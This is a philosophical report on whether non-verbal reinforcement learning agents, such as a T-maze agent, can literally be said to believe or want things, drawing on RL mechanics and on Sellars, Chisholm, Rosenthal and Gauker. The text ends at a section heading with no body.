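# Can Reinforcement Learning Agents That Cannot Speak Have Beliefs, Desires and Awareness?

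## What a non-verbal reinforcement learning agent is, and what serious ascription would require

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. People who build or watch such agents often say that an agent "believes" the door is on the left, "wants" the reward or is "aware" of an obstacle. Statements like these, which attribute mental states to something, are called ascriptions. Many of them concern non-verbal agents, which neither produce nor understand sentences and so can never confirm or deny them. Philosophers disagree about whether such ascriptions can be literally true or are only a manner of speaking borrowed from talk about people.

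In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match against the Korean professional Lee Sedol. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87", as quoted in Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. He later placed the mistake at move 79. NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant "just" the output of the program's value net. Google's announcement of the program, *AlphaGo*, describes the value net as a neural network that predicts the winner; a separate policy network selects the next move. The value net's output was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87.

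Hassabis's explanation is compatible with two views. On the first, AlphaGo had no thoughts, and the word "thought" stood in for a number. On the second, AlphaGo did think that it was winning, and that thought consisted in the high number. The word "just" suggests that Hassabis leaned towards the first view, but the facts about the network are the same either way.

In 2026, non-verbal agents are used in games, robotics and automatic control, but many of the leading AI agents run on large language models. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents have both, and its argument draws on the natural-language records these agents use to work. An agent whose memory is a list of numbers has no such records, so a case for its beliefs needs other evidence.

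### Observation, action, reward and value

At each time step the agent receives an observation and carries out an action. The environment then supplies a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, today usually a trained neural network. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. In most set-ups later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so that the return is

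r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* uses this value in a maze the agent has to escape, because it makes quicker escapes worth more.

Many agents learn a value function, an estimate of the return to be expected. The version that matters most here is the action-value function Q. For a situation s and an action a, it gives the expected return if the agent does a now and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the equation

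Q(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward for the action, and s′ is the agent's next situation. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the value of the best action a′ available in s′, and γ discounts that value by one step. E is the expectation, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Because Q appears on both sides, the equation passes value backwards from the reward to the steps that lead up to it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a corridor 50 steps long, a treasure worth 4 in one of the two arms, and γ set to 0.98. At the junction, the correct turn has a value of 4 because the episode ends there. One step earlier, the best action has a value of 0.98 × 4 = 3.92. At the start of the corridor, it is 0.98⁵⁰ × 4, or about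 1.46.

An agent begins with poor estimates of these values and improves them through experience. After each step, the learning procedure compares the current estimate of Q(s,a) with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and shifts the estimate a little towards that sum. The agent doesn't need to be told which action was correct, but it has to try actions out. Purely random steps would seldom take it to the end of a long corridor, so Lambrechts and colleagues made half of their agent's exploratory moves go forward.

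The equation assumes that the agent observes its whole situation. When it doesn't, as is often the case, the history of past observations and actions has to take the place of s. A recurrent neural network handles this with a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the previous list and the newest input. In this field, "memory" means only such stored numbers. "Internal state" is slightly broader and covers all the numbers active inside the network at a given moment, including any memory it carries forward. As technical terms, "observation", "memory" and "reward" refer to inputs, stored numbers and a training signal, so someone who denies that agents have minds can use them consistently, even though they sound like mental terms.

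Agents also differ in how they choose. A model-free agent chooses by stored action values or habits, without predicting what its action will lead to. A model-based agent can compute what would probably follow from each action and compare the results. If an experimenter blocks one arm of a maze, the model-based agent can change its route as soon as its model includes the block, whereas the model-free agent has to keep running into the block until its stored values fall.

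A planning agent can also act to find something out. *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* (2023) describes one that started a T-maze with its back to a coloured cue. It always stepped forward, turned round to look at the cue and then went to the correct side. A comparison agent picked a side at random unless a chance action turned it towards the cue, in which case it also went to the correct side.

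The division between the two families is not sharp. AlphaGo, for example, combined learned networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that their field struggles to define "model-based" and "model-free" precisely, and that it has standard mathematical models of environments but no standard model of an agent.

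### The agent in the T-maze

In the maze that Lambrechts and colleagues used, the first observation shows unambiguously where the treasure is. Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *An Accumulation-of-Evidence Task Using Visual Pulses for Mice Navigating in Virtual Reality*, gave mice a harder version. The mice ran down a virtual corridor where towers appeared briefly on either side, on average 7.7 per metre on one side and 2.3 on the other. The arm on the side with more towers held a drink. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, found that a simulated network could learn a task of this type from rewards alone. As they point out, the learner has to discover that neither the order of the cues nor the side of the last one matters. It has to count the cues on each side and compare the totals, long before any reward arrives.

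The running example is a simplified version of these tasks. An agent enters a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in the left or the right arm, each equally likely, and nothing in the other arm. Cues flash on both sides, and each cue has a three in four chance of appearing on the side of the reward. The agent then passes through a stretch of corridor with no cues and must turn left or right at the end. Suppose four cues have appeared on the left and two on the right. Each left cue multiplies the odds in favour of "left" by three and each right cue divides them by three, so the odds are 3² = 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If the agent has learned well, its value for turning left is 0.9 and its value for turning right is 0.1, so it turns left. An onlooker says that the agent believes the reward is on the left.

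Researchers in this field already use the word "belief" in a sense that can cause confusion. Lambrechts and colleagues define the belief as the probability distribution over the possible states of the environment given the history so far, which in the example is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. Anyone who has the history and the rules of the maze can work this out with Bayes' rule, and the result is the same whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to it. The onlooker's claim was about the agent rather than the history.

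To choose well at the junction, the agent needs to remember only which side was ahead, which is a single bit of information. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured this in networks that learned a T-maze with one clear cue by imitating an expert instead of from reward. With a one-bit cue, the successful networks carried between 1 and 1.5 bits along the corridor and nothing after the junction. An agent that must also estimate action values needs somewhat more, because 0.9 and 0.6 call for the same turn but are different values. So "it believes the reward is on the left" and "it is 90% confident that the reward is on the left" may require the same network to retain different information.

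### Four readings of one sentence

The onlooker's sentence has at least four readings.

- Literal in the sense used of people: the agent has a state of the same kind as a person has who believes that her keys are in the drawer, though in a network instead of a brain.
- Literal by analogical extension: the speaker means the sentence as true or false, but with a concept stretched from speakers to non-speakers and with stated limits. The state depends on the cues, guides the turn and can be mistaken, for example, while the agent cannot assert anything or give a reason.
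- Courtesy: the speaker borrows the word for something that she holds not to be a belief, as people say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold.
- Useful for prediction: the speaker treats the agent as a believer because this helps her to foresee what it will do, and makes no claim that the sentence is true.

A serious ascription is one meant in either of the two literal ways. The analogical reading draws most on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that the concept of thought is modelled on speech. The predictive reading resembles Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, although Dennett did not regard beliefs as mere fictions. "Courtesy ascription" is a convenient label, not an established term.

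The philosopher Carrie Figdor divides the field in a similar way in her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, which deals with claims such as that neurons "believe". According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book, she considers four interpretations of such claims (nonsense, metaphor, technical and literal) and defends the literal one by eliminating the rest. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor writes that people may learn about minds from the human case, but it does not follow that humans set the standard for correct ascription. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she names the technical interpretation as the strongest competitor. On that view, the same word refers to something different, so "believes" means a piece of behaviour or a lesser capacity. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a literalist*, objects that Figdor's case relies on controversial interpretations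 of scientific modelling, and that it would not show a radical change in psychological concepts even if those interpretations were right. The four readings given earlier do not include the nonsense interpretation because it is a judgement about them: if it is correct, neither literal reading is available for a maze agent.

Speakers do not always make clear which reading they intend. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, quote a research paper according to which a card-playing program called SmartBot can "believe" that one of its cards has no valid value. Alfred, a sceptic they invent, dismisses all such talk as sloppy speech. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute degrees of confidence to language models mean it literally. These scientists support their attributions with measurements,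 which would be strange if they thought there was no fact to measure. The argument is weaker for maze agents, because a researcher can use the technical definition of "belief" to measure it in a recurrent network without claiming anything about minds.

Keeling and Street also separate what a speaker means from whether the claim is true. They hold that the attributions are literal, that the states plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that the usual measurements might miss them even if they exist. A serious ascription can therefore be false of every agent anyone has applied it to.

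### Four tests of seriousness

If the wording does not settle the matter, the four tests below can help. They are a working tool made for this report and do not come from the literature. The predictive reading requires only good predictions, and an ascription made as a courtesy does not have to pass any of the tests. A serious ascription should do reasonably well on all four. Even then, it would remain open whether the agent has beliefs in the sense that people do or only by analogy.

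*Can the ascription be false for reasons independent of the ascriber?* An ascription can be true even when the ascribed belief is false. After four cues on the left and two on the right, the reward is on the right one time in ten. The agent then has a false belief, but the onlooker who ascribed it may be correct. The onlooker is wrong if, for instance, the agent has learned nothing and turns left in every maze. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a game in which the agent must collect objects of the same colour as a signal column. The task seemed to require the agent to remember the colour, but in preliminary experiments an agent without any memory learned to move so that the column always stayed in view. It would have been natural to say that this agent remembered the colour, but false, even if saying so suited the speaker. The fact that makes an ascription false might be a pattern in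 what the agent would do in other circumstances, rather than something inside the network.

A serious ascription of belief would also have to support predictions about cases not yet seen. In the training maze, "it believes the reward is on the left" and "it turns to the side with more cues" predict the same turn, so success there favours neither. Their predictions differ when the agent gets new options or obstacles. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulated T-maze agents that could lose the contents of their memory. With a 40% chance of loss, the agent learned to gather more observations of the object it had to remember; with a 70% chance, it learned to go back and check again after it seemed to have forgotten; with no memory at all, it guessed. Describing what an agent believes, and when it has lost track, fits this range of behaviour better than describing a fixed response. But these agents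 learned to check during training. A stricter test would give the chance to check to an agent that had never had it.

Failure in a new case is hard to interpret. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine the argument that language models lack some mental capacity because their performance breaks down when the task changes. They reply that a breakdown counts against the capacity only if no explanation that preserves the capacity is equally good. People make systematic errors too. If the maze agent turns the wrong way after a corridor twice the usual length, perhaps it never had a belief about the reward, or perhaps it had one and lost it, as a mouse might. For the test to have any force, whoever makes the ascription should say beforehand which failures would count against it.

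A serious ascription of a mental state would have to survive knowledge of the mechanism behind the behaviour. Hassabis's remark about the value net sounds like an admission that it does not. Grzankowski and colleagues show that anyone using such a remark to reject the ascription would have to establish that the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and that the mechanical explanation is better. Most people accept that a neurophysiological account of a human action is compatible with an account in terms of beliefs, so anyone who thinks a network is different needs an argument. Knowledge of the mechanism does defeat an ascription when it reveals that something other than the supposed mental state explains the behaviour, as with the column that never left the agent's view.

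A further difficulty is that a simple agent's mechanism might leave nothing for an ascription of content to explain, though it would not contradict the ascription. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people take talk of content more seriously for humans than for pocket calculators because a calculator's circuits already explain everything one wants to know about it. An agent that carries one bit down a corridor may be closer to the calculator than to a human.

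*Is its content definite enough to exclude rivals?* The onlooker said that the agent believes the reward is on the left. She could equally have said that it believes there were more cues on the left, or that it should turn left, because in the ordinary maze these always go together. Action values do not help much, because they combine the probability of a reward with its size. A value of 0.9 for turning left can come from a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.9, or from a reward of 3 with a probability of 0.3.

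Experimenters can distinguish the candidates by changing the task. *ALER* (2026) used mazes in which a rule can alter the turn that a cue calls for, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a named feature from a network's internal state. With a single inversion rule, probes on several parts of the network recovered the original cue, the rule and the required turn without error. Under a harder combination of rules, a probe on one part recovered the cue with an accuracy of 0.99 but the required turn with only 0.63, or 0.87 when only successful runs were counted. A network's record of the cue is therefore distinct from its record of the required turn, so evidence for one is not yet evidence for the other, and neither is a record of where the reward is.

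Human beliefs are not perfectly definite either, so it would be unfair to demand that an ascription rule out every rival. Grzankowski and colleagues raise a related worry about how to define belief. A definition fine enough to require that believers feel discomfort at contrary evidence, as people typically do, would exclude every maze agent, while a coarse enough definition would include existing chess computers.

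## The concept of thought as modelled on speech

People report what someone thinks by using a sentence the thinker could have said aloud. The onlooker at the T-maze does the same when she says the agent believes the reward is on the left, although this agent could not have said it. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, three lectures he gave in London in March 1956, Sellars used a story about imaginary ancestors to trace the concept of thought back to talk about speech.

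Sellars's story answers a puzzle about privacy. Each person seems to know her own thoughts in a way that nobody else does, yet other people can know what she thinks and use the same words to say so. Sellars found fault with two empiricist accounts of what thoughts are. The first treats thoughts as spoken words, but people think far more than they say. The second treats a thought as only a disposition to behave intelligently, which is circular because it is hard to explain what makes behaviour intelligent without mentioning thinking. Sellars wanted to keep the older view that thoughts are inner episodes which speech expresses, but he dropped the ideas that people know their own thoughts infallibly and that thoughts resemble sensations such as itches.

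### Jones and the hungry person

The ancestors speak what Sellars calls a Rylean language, after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that the idea of private inner episodes is a category mistake. The language's basic vocabulary covers only public objects and their public properties, but it also includes "and", "not", "all" and the subjunctive conditional. The ancestors can therefore say what a person would do if it rained, but they have no words for thoughts, feelings or sensations.

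The ancestors first learn to talk about meaning. They can now say that "rot" means red, that an utterance is about the moon, or that it is true. For Sellars, such statements carry information about an utterance's causes and effects but are not shorthand for a list of them. For example, saying that "es regnet" means it is raining implies that German speakers utter it in much the same circumstances as English speakers say "it is raining". Thoughts are also about things and can be true or false. The ancestors therefore already have a vocabulary with the right structure for describing thoughts, but they apply it only to what people say aloud.

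Next they learn to make theories. A theory in this sense postulates unobserved things to explain observed ones, as the kinetic theory of gases explains pressure and temperature by the motion of molecules. People who invent theories usually start from a model, a set of familiar objects that behave in familiar ways. They add what Sellars calls a commentary, which limits the likeness between the familiar objects and the new ones. Molecules also give Sellars an example of a harmless sense of "inner", because air that seems still contains molecules in rapid motion, whereas flammable wood contains no hidden fire.

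A genius named Jones then notices that his fellows behave intelligently both when they talk their way through a task and when they keep silent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* illustrates this with someone who changes a kitchen tap, sometimes reading the instructions aloud, sometimes announcing the next step and sometimes working without a word. Jones proposes that spoken words are the last stage of a process that begins with "inner speech", and that this process also goes on when no words come out. In Sellars's own example, a hungry person says "Here is an edible object" and then eats it. According to Jones's theory, the person ate because they were hungry and had inwardly uttered that sentence, not because they said it aloud.

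Because Jones models the inner episodes on utterances, he can describe them in all the terms that he used for the meaning of utterances, saying for example that an episode is about food or that it means a particular thing. His commentary then rules out the other features of speech, so the episodes involve no hidden moving tongue and no sound. Jones also does not mean the words that people sometimes seem to hear in their heads, because he does not yet have the concept of a mental image.

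Jones's theory leaves open what thoughts are made of. He introduces them by their role in explaining behaviour, without defining them in terms of behaviour or nerves, and later science may discover what plays that role. Sellars remarks that many people would already identify thoughts with complex events in the cortex that function like a calculating machine. Jones's concept of thought therefore does not exclude a neural network merely because of the material it runs on.

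The ancestors learn to report their own thoughts only at the end. At first, Dick can conclude that he is thinking that p only from the same behavioural evidence that Tom uses when watching him. Jones then trains Dick by applauding when he says "I am thinking that p" and the evidence strongly supports it, and frowning when it does not. In time Dick gives fairly reliable reports without having to observe his own behaviour, and the ancestors begin to speak of each person's privileged access to his own thoughts.

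According to the theory, Dick had thoughts before his training, but he could report them as thoughts only by studying his own behaviour. So an agent's inability to report a state does not show that the state is missing. Rosenthal (2025), in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, reads Sellars as holding that thoughts occur independently of first-person access to them, and even as allowing that people might never have gained such access. But Dick could always talk about food, rain and his neighbours, while a maze agent cannot talk about anything. An argument that we attribute beliefs to the agent only as a courtesy has to rest on this complete lack of speech, not just on its inability to report its own states.

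### Meaning as functional classification

Jones takes his idea of content from talk about what words mean, which Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as functional classification*, treats as a way of classifying words. From the sentence "'Et' in French means and", an English speaker learns that "et" has the role in French that "and" has in English, because the speaker already knows how to use "and". The sentence doesn't link "et" to a thing, though it seems to, since there is no thing called "and" for the word to stand for.

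Dot quotes make the classification explicit. Ordinary quotation marks around "and" name the English word, while dots around it, as in •and•, form a common noun for anything in any language that plays the role "and" plays in English. The statement about French then becomes "'Et's in French are •and•s", which has the same form as "These pieces are bishops". A chess piece is a bishop because of how it moves, whatever it is made of, and a word is similarly an •and• because of the role it plays in its language.

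*Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching* (Gauker, 2025) describes three kinds of moves that make up such a role. Language-entry transitions lead from circumstances to words, intra-linguistic moves lead from words to other words, and language-departure transitions lead from words to actions. Suppose a woman walks through the T-maze in the agent's place. She sees the cues and says "The reward is on the left", concludes that it is not on the right, and turns left. Her sentence is a •the reward is on the left•, and so is a German sentence with the same role. If she does the same without speaking, Jones will ascribe to her an inner •the reward is on the left•. It has no sound or spelling, but it stands in corresponding relations to the cues, to her other thoughts and to her turn. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) accordingly describes Sellars's approach to both meaning and intentionality,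 the "aboutness" of thoughts, as functionalist.

A thought can have such a role without having a grammar. Rosenthal points out that people can often express one thought equally well in sentences with different structures, and that it would be arbitrary to pick one of these structures as the thought's own. On this reading, Jones transfers from speech to thought the meaning of a whole utterance and its force, which makes it an assertion or a wish, for example. Under Jerry Fodor's language-of-thought hypothesis, thoughts must also have an internal structure like that of sentences. If Rosenthal is right, failing to find a subject and a predicate in an agent's list of numbers is not enough to show that the list isn't a thought.

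### The order of conceiving and the order of being

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm defended the opposite view in an exchange of letters with Sellars published in 1958. In a passage that Rosenthal quotes, he wrote that thoughts "would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities". Sellars could agree with this much. Thoughts come before speech in the order of being, which concerns what depends on what, because they cause speech, but speech comes first in the order of conceiving, which concerns how people understand things. Similarly, the pressure of a gas depends on its molecules, but people could measure pressure before they had the concept of a molecule. Rosenthal's example is the gene, which biologists first posited as whatever carries hereditary information and which no one saw through a microscope until later.

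The dispute is therefore about explanation. Marras, in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, describes Sellars as explaining the intentionality of thoughts by the meaning of intelligent speech, whereas the classical tradition explained the meaning of speech by the intentionality of thoughts. The speech has to be "nonparroting", so Jones could not use a parrot's squawk of "Here is an edible object" as a model for thought.

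If people understand thought by way of speech, it does not follow that only speakers think. Sellars does lean a little towards restricting thought to speakers. He describes thoughts as episodes in "language-using animals", and he mentions the idea that people acquire the ability to think in the course of learning to speak. Gauker takes him to assert this idea, but in that sentence Sellars says only that Jones's theory is compatible with it. As Jones first states it, the theory is only about his fellow speakers.

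### An argument for courtesy

Sellars does not set out the following argument in the lectures, but his account supplies the premises for it.

1. People form the concept of a thought on the model of speech.
2. The words that give a thought's content, such as "that the reward is on the left", classify it by the role that a sentence plays in a language.
3. A non-speaker has no states with such a role.
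4. Therefore these words apply to a non-speaker only by courtesy.

The argument depends only on the account of how people describe thoughts, not on psychological nominalism, Sellars's broader thesis that all awareness of kinds and facts is linguistic.

Chisholm would have rejected the idea that thought should be modelled on speech. In *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, he took up Franz Brentano's thesis that intentionality is peculiar to mental phenomena and that nothing physical shows anything like it. Three decades later, in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, Chisholm (1984) argued that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. He complained that most philosophers of language reversed this explanation, holding that a person could think about horses only by using words that already referred to them. He proposed choosing whichever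 approach gave the simpler conceptual scheme.

His own scheme defines belief without inner speech. In the basic case, a believer attributes a property to himself. Beliefs about other things build on this. For example, a man who attributes to himself the property of living across the street from exactly one person, who is married, indirectly attributes being married to that neighbour. Similarly, to believe that the reward is on the left might be to attribute to oneself the property of having a reward on one's left. The definition doesn't involve sentences, so the maze agent's inability to speak would not count against its having beliefs.

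That does not bring the agent much closer to having beliefs. Chisholm requires a believer who can grasp the property, and he leaves "attributing" undefined, so his account offers no way to find out whether a network attributes a property to itself or merely changes state when cues flash. He also holds that only those who have the concept of truth can accept propositions as true. Brentano's thesis, if it holds strictly, seems to count against beliefs in any agent that is a purely physical mechanism. Siding with Chisholm therefore removes one reason for calling the onlooker's statement a courtesy, without providing a reason to take it literally.

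Rosenthal defends the priority of speech by arguing against introspection as the source of the concept of a thought, though it is the obvious alternative. To be aware of a thought as the thought that it is raining, a person already needs the concept of such a thought, and Rosenthal sees no way consciousness alone could produce that concept. Speech can provide it, because people can sort utterances by their connections with one another, with the surroundings and with behaviour, without first knowing the thoughts behind them.

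Chisholm also objected to this. In one of his letters, he asked whether the ancestors would see, if they reflected a little on their statements about meaning, that these entail statements about the speakers' thoughts. Rosenthal answers that the entailment depends on Jones's theory, which everyone has now absorbed so thoroughly that the connection seems obvious. His answer explains why the entailment would seem obvious if the story were true, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that sounds with no thoughts behind them would have no meaning for the ancestors to discuss.

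The premise that people model the concept of thought on speech therefore depends largely on whether anyone can explain meaning without mentioning thoughts. According to Paul Grice's influential account, nobody can, because what a speaker means depends on what she intends her hearers to believe or do. If so, Jones could not have understood speech before he had the concept of an intention. Rosenthal replies that Grice's account treats a liar and an honest speaker alike, since each intends the hearer to believe something. In Rosenthal's view, the liar only pretends to mean something. This is a serious drawback, because people ordinarily hold liars to what they meant. The premise is thus defensible but open to doubt.

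### How much of a role the agent's states have

Even if the premise is true and content words classify states by their roles, it is still an open question whether the agent's states lack the role entirely. When more cues have appeared on the left, the trained agent's state arises from the cues and leads to a left turn, as the woman's remark did. The main difference is in what happens between the cues and the turn. From "The reward is on the left" she can infer that the right arm is empty, that somebody put a reward in the maze, and that a friend who went right will come back with nothing. The agent's low value for the right arm is a weak counterpart of her first conclusion, but the agent has no counterpart of the other two.

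Roles match only roughly between speakers too. Gauker notes that the German word "Gewohnheit" can mean a habit or a custom, so a translator has to decide case by case. Rosenthal thinks that the content of a thought depends on its connections with all the thinker's other thoughts, and he accepts that, as a result, no two people ever have thoughts with exactly the same content. He replies that people seldom expect exact sameness of anything, whether colour, size or shape, and that differences do not matter if they affect neither conduct nor communication. This reply is convincing for two people but less convincing for the agent, because the difference between its state and the woman's would show as soon as someone changed the task or asked a question.

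Sellars's roles also involve rules. A speaker who says that the reward is on the left and then immediately says that it is on the right has made a mistake, and other people can criticise her for it. Training penalises the agent's wrong turns, but a penalty is not obviously a criticism. But as Gauker explains, Sellars does not require a rule-follower to understand the rule, only that evolution or a suitable kind of learning has shaped its behaviour to conform to a whole system of rules. Reinforcement learning might be a suitable kind, though in a T-maze it shapes a single choice, which is hardly a system. Rosenthal suspects that the rules of speech merely summarise very complicated dispositions. If so, the role requires nothing normative beyond those dispositions, and the objection to the agent is that its state plays so little of the role.

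Gauker doubts that anyone can spell out these roles. The inference from "x is a dog" to "x is an animal" does not distinguish "dog" from "cat", because "x is a cat" permits the same conclusion. A rule that lets people say "That is a dog" whenever they are looking at a dog in sunlight also fails, because the dog may look like a sheep. If nobody can state what makes a word a •dog•, nobody can state exactly what an agent's state would need in order to count as one. This difficulty weakens the argument for courtesy, but it is equally a problem for anyone who wants to prove that the agent's state has enough of the role.

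### Talking to oneself and talking to others

Gauker mainly criticises the kind of speech that Jones takes as his model. The hungry person says "Here is an edible object" to nobody in particular. In an example that Sellars used in class, a man arrives at a mailbox and tells himself that he forgot to bring the letters. Gauker objects that such remarks achieve nothing, since the hungry person has no reason to speak before he eats. The same sentence is useful to a hungry hearer who has not recognised the food. Gauker argues that Jones would have done better to model thought on conversations in which people exchange information and make plans, and that this choice of model leads Sellars to neglect how people use language to communicate.

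Gauker suspects that Sellars avoided modelling thought on conversation because he feared a regress. If speakers had to represent the rules of conversation to follow them, conversation would presuppose thought, and Jones could not use it to explain what thought is. Gauker denies that speakers have to represent the rules. When a tourist asks him the way to a church, he gives directions without considering the tourist's intentions or any rules.

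A conversational model would put the maze agent further from thought, because the agent has nobody to inform or answer. But Gauker does not hold that all thinking resembles speech. He believes that learning a language and choosing words must involve another kind of thinking, which uses mental images that need not be conscious. For instance, a person reassembling a tap uses imagery to recognise that two parts will fit before trying them. The encyclopedia introduced Jones's theory with much the same kind of silent work, so if Gauker is right, Jones was too quick to attribute that work to inner speech.

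However, imagery would still fall short of belief. For Gauker, a mental image of a dog does not classify the animal as a dog. An agent could find its way through mazes by a similar process without having any state with the content that the reward is on the left.

### Whether a model limits what a theory applies to

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because the model a theory starts from does not determine what the theory is true of. Physicists modelled molecules on small solid bodies. Unlike billiard balls, molecules have no colour or polished surface, but they do literally have mass. Sellars himself denies that "mass", as the kinetic theory uses it for molecules, is short for some description in terms of what people can observe. A word can be extended from familiar things to very unfamiliar ones and still be used literally, provided that the commentary on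 the model makes clear what does not carry over.

Jones extended terms such as "about food" from utterances to silent episodes. A successor could extend them again, from speakers who happen to be silent to animals or agents that never speak, if this helped to explain their behaviour. Rosenthal considers a related proposal, to leave speech out and identify thoughts directly by their connections with perception, behaviour and one another. He objects that this would not explain how people first came to identify any states as thoughts. But that objection concerns the origin of the concept, so people who already have the concept could still apply it more widely.

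A defender of the courtesy view can answer that the two extensions differ in how much of the model they keep. Billiard balls stripped of colour and polish still have mass, speed and impact, which explain the pressure of a gas. Speech stripped of tongue and sound likewise keeps the roles of its sentences, which explain why the hungry person eats. If language is removed too, it is unclear what would make an inner state concern food in particular. Suppose that all and only the red things in the neighbourhood are edible. When Jones wants to know whether silent Dick is thinking "Here is an edible object" or "Here is something red", he can recall what Dick said earlier, or ask him. He can do neither with a creature that has never spoken, and the words he uses for the content of its thought may lack what gave them their use.

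The strength of this answer depends on how far other evidence can replace speech. Sellars says that overt behaviour counts as evidence for thoughts by the logic of the concept, and speech is only one kind of overt behaviour. An experimenter could offer the silent creature red stones and green fruit, or put the maze agent's reward on the side with fewer cues and see how the agent adapts. Such tests narrow the content down, but they are unlikely to make it as precise as a sentence, because it is hard to imagine what a maze agent could do that would distinguish "the reward is on the left" from "the left arm is not empty". A non-speaker therefore loses some precision of content, but not all of it.

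Rosenthal is willing to attribute thoughts to creatures without language. He doubts only that these thoughts show the regularities that come with grammar. Anyone who can say that John loves Mary can also say that Mary loves John, and a speaker who can think one can also think the other, but he sees no serious reason to expect this in a creature without language.

### The onlooker's sentence again

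Jones introduced inner speech to explain intelligent behaviour that is not habitual, and the agent in the ordinary T-maze shows very little of that. When a model-free agent has run the same maze thousands of times, "habit" describes its left turn well enough. A planning agent that found its way round a newly blocked corridor would be a better candidate for Jones's explanation, since it would have to combine what it had recorded about the reward with what it had just learned about the block.

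If explaining an agent's behaviour did require inner states of this sort, the argument for courtesy would raise a problem about the words after "that" in the onlooker's statement. It would not show that the agent lacks such states or that the statement is false. The onlooker has used an English sentence to label a state that plays only a small part of that sentence's role. Like Jones, she should give her hearers a commentary. She could say that the state supports few further conclusions, and that nothing settles whether it concerns a reward or merely an arm that is not empty. With these limits stated, she can mean her statement literally, as an analogical ascription. If she leaves them out, her hearers may expect the agent to draw conclusions that it cannot draw.

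A stricter critic could insist that a state which supports so few inferences has no content, so no commentary can justify the ascription. Dogs are a difficulty for this critic, because they find food as a hungry person does but cannot say "Here is an edible object". In later work, Sellars himself asked how an animal without language can represent its surroundings.

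## Representation without language in Sellars's later work

Sellars's answer drew on experiments with rats in mazes. The psychologist Edward Tolman had concluded from many such experiments that a rat finds its way by a "cognitive map", an inner model of its surroundings that tracks where the rat is in relation to its goal, and not just by attaching a response to each stimulus. Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars’s Practical Philosophy*, point out that Sellars mentioned cognitive maps as early as 1949, seven years before the London lectures. They argue that he later used Tolman's idea to make sense of Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim in the *Tractatus* that a sentence is a picture of a fact. The result was his theory of picturing, which he developed between 1960 and 1981. Picturing is a causal, map-like correspondence between states of a system and things in its surroundings.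 The theory allows non-speakers a good deal more than the story of Jones does.

### Road maps and Jumblese

One of Sellars's examples is a road map that shows Urbana and Chicago. The size of Urbana's circle represents the town's population, and the circle's position relative to Chicago's represents the distance and direction between the two. The map therefore needs no word for "populous" or "south of".

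Sellars thought that sentences could work in the same way, and he invented a language called Jumblese to show how. Where English adds a predicate to a name, Jumblese changes the way the name is written. Suppose that bold type means that a thing is red, italics mean that it is brown, and one name above another means that one thing is on top of the other. Koons and Sachs can then write "The red tomato is on top of the brown table" as

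**tomato**  
*table*

O'Shea, in *Historical Reflections on Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) on Thought and Representation*, writes the sentence "The red and triangular object a is larger than the blue square b" as two letters, and replaces the adjectives with the letters' slope, weight, case and typeface.

Sellars wanted to do without predicates partly because he was a nominalist, who held that only particular things exist and not universals such as redness. A separate word for "red" tempts people to look for a separate entity that it stands for. Jumblese is also relevant to studying neural networks, because a researcher who looks for one symbol that means "reward" and another that means "left" may find neither, even if the network represents which side the reward is on by how a single state varies.

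Picturing is a relation between two sets of relations, such as the arrangement of circles on paper and the arrangement of towns on the ground. It differs from meaning, which for Sellars is a word's role, not a link between the word and a thing. If meaning doesn't connect thought with the world, something else has to, or thought would be what the philosopher John McDowell calls "frictionless spinning in a void". Koons and Sachs think picturing provides this connection. Sachs's *In Defense of Picturing* (2018) describes it as a theory of the non-linguistic representations animals use to navigate.

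Correspondences are easy to find, however. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, imagines a correspondence between a college football team's record of wins and losses and the growth of a tree in Cleveland, but the record does not picture the tree. Koons and Sachs similarly point out that two lists of items with no causal links between them can be matched in indefinitely many ways, and that one way seems obvious only to people used to reading across a page. A theory of picturing therefore has to explain which correspondences count as picturing.

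### The robot and its tape

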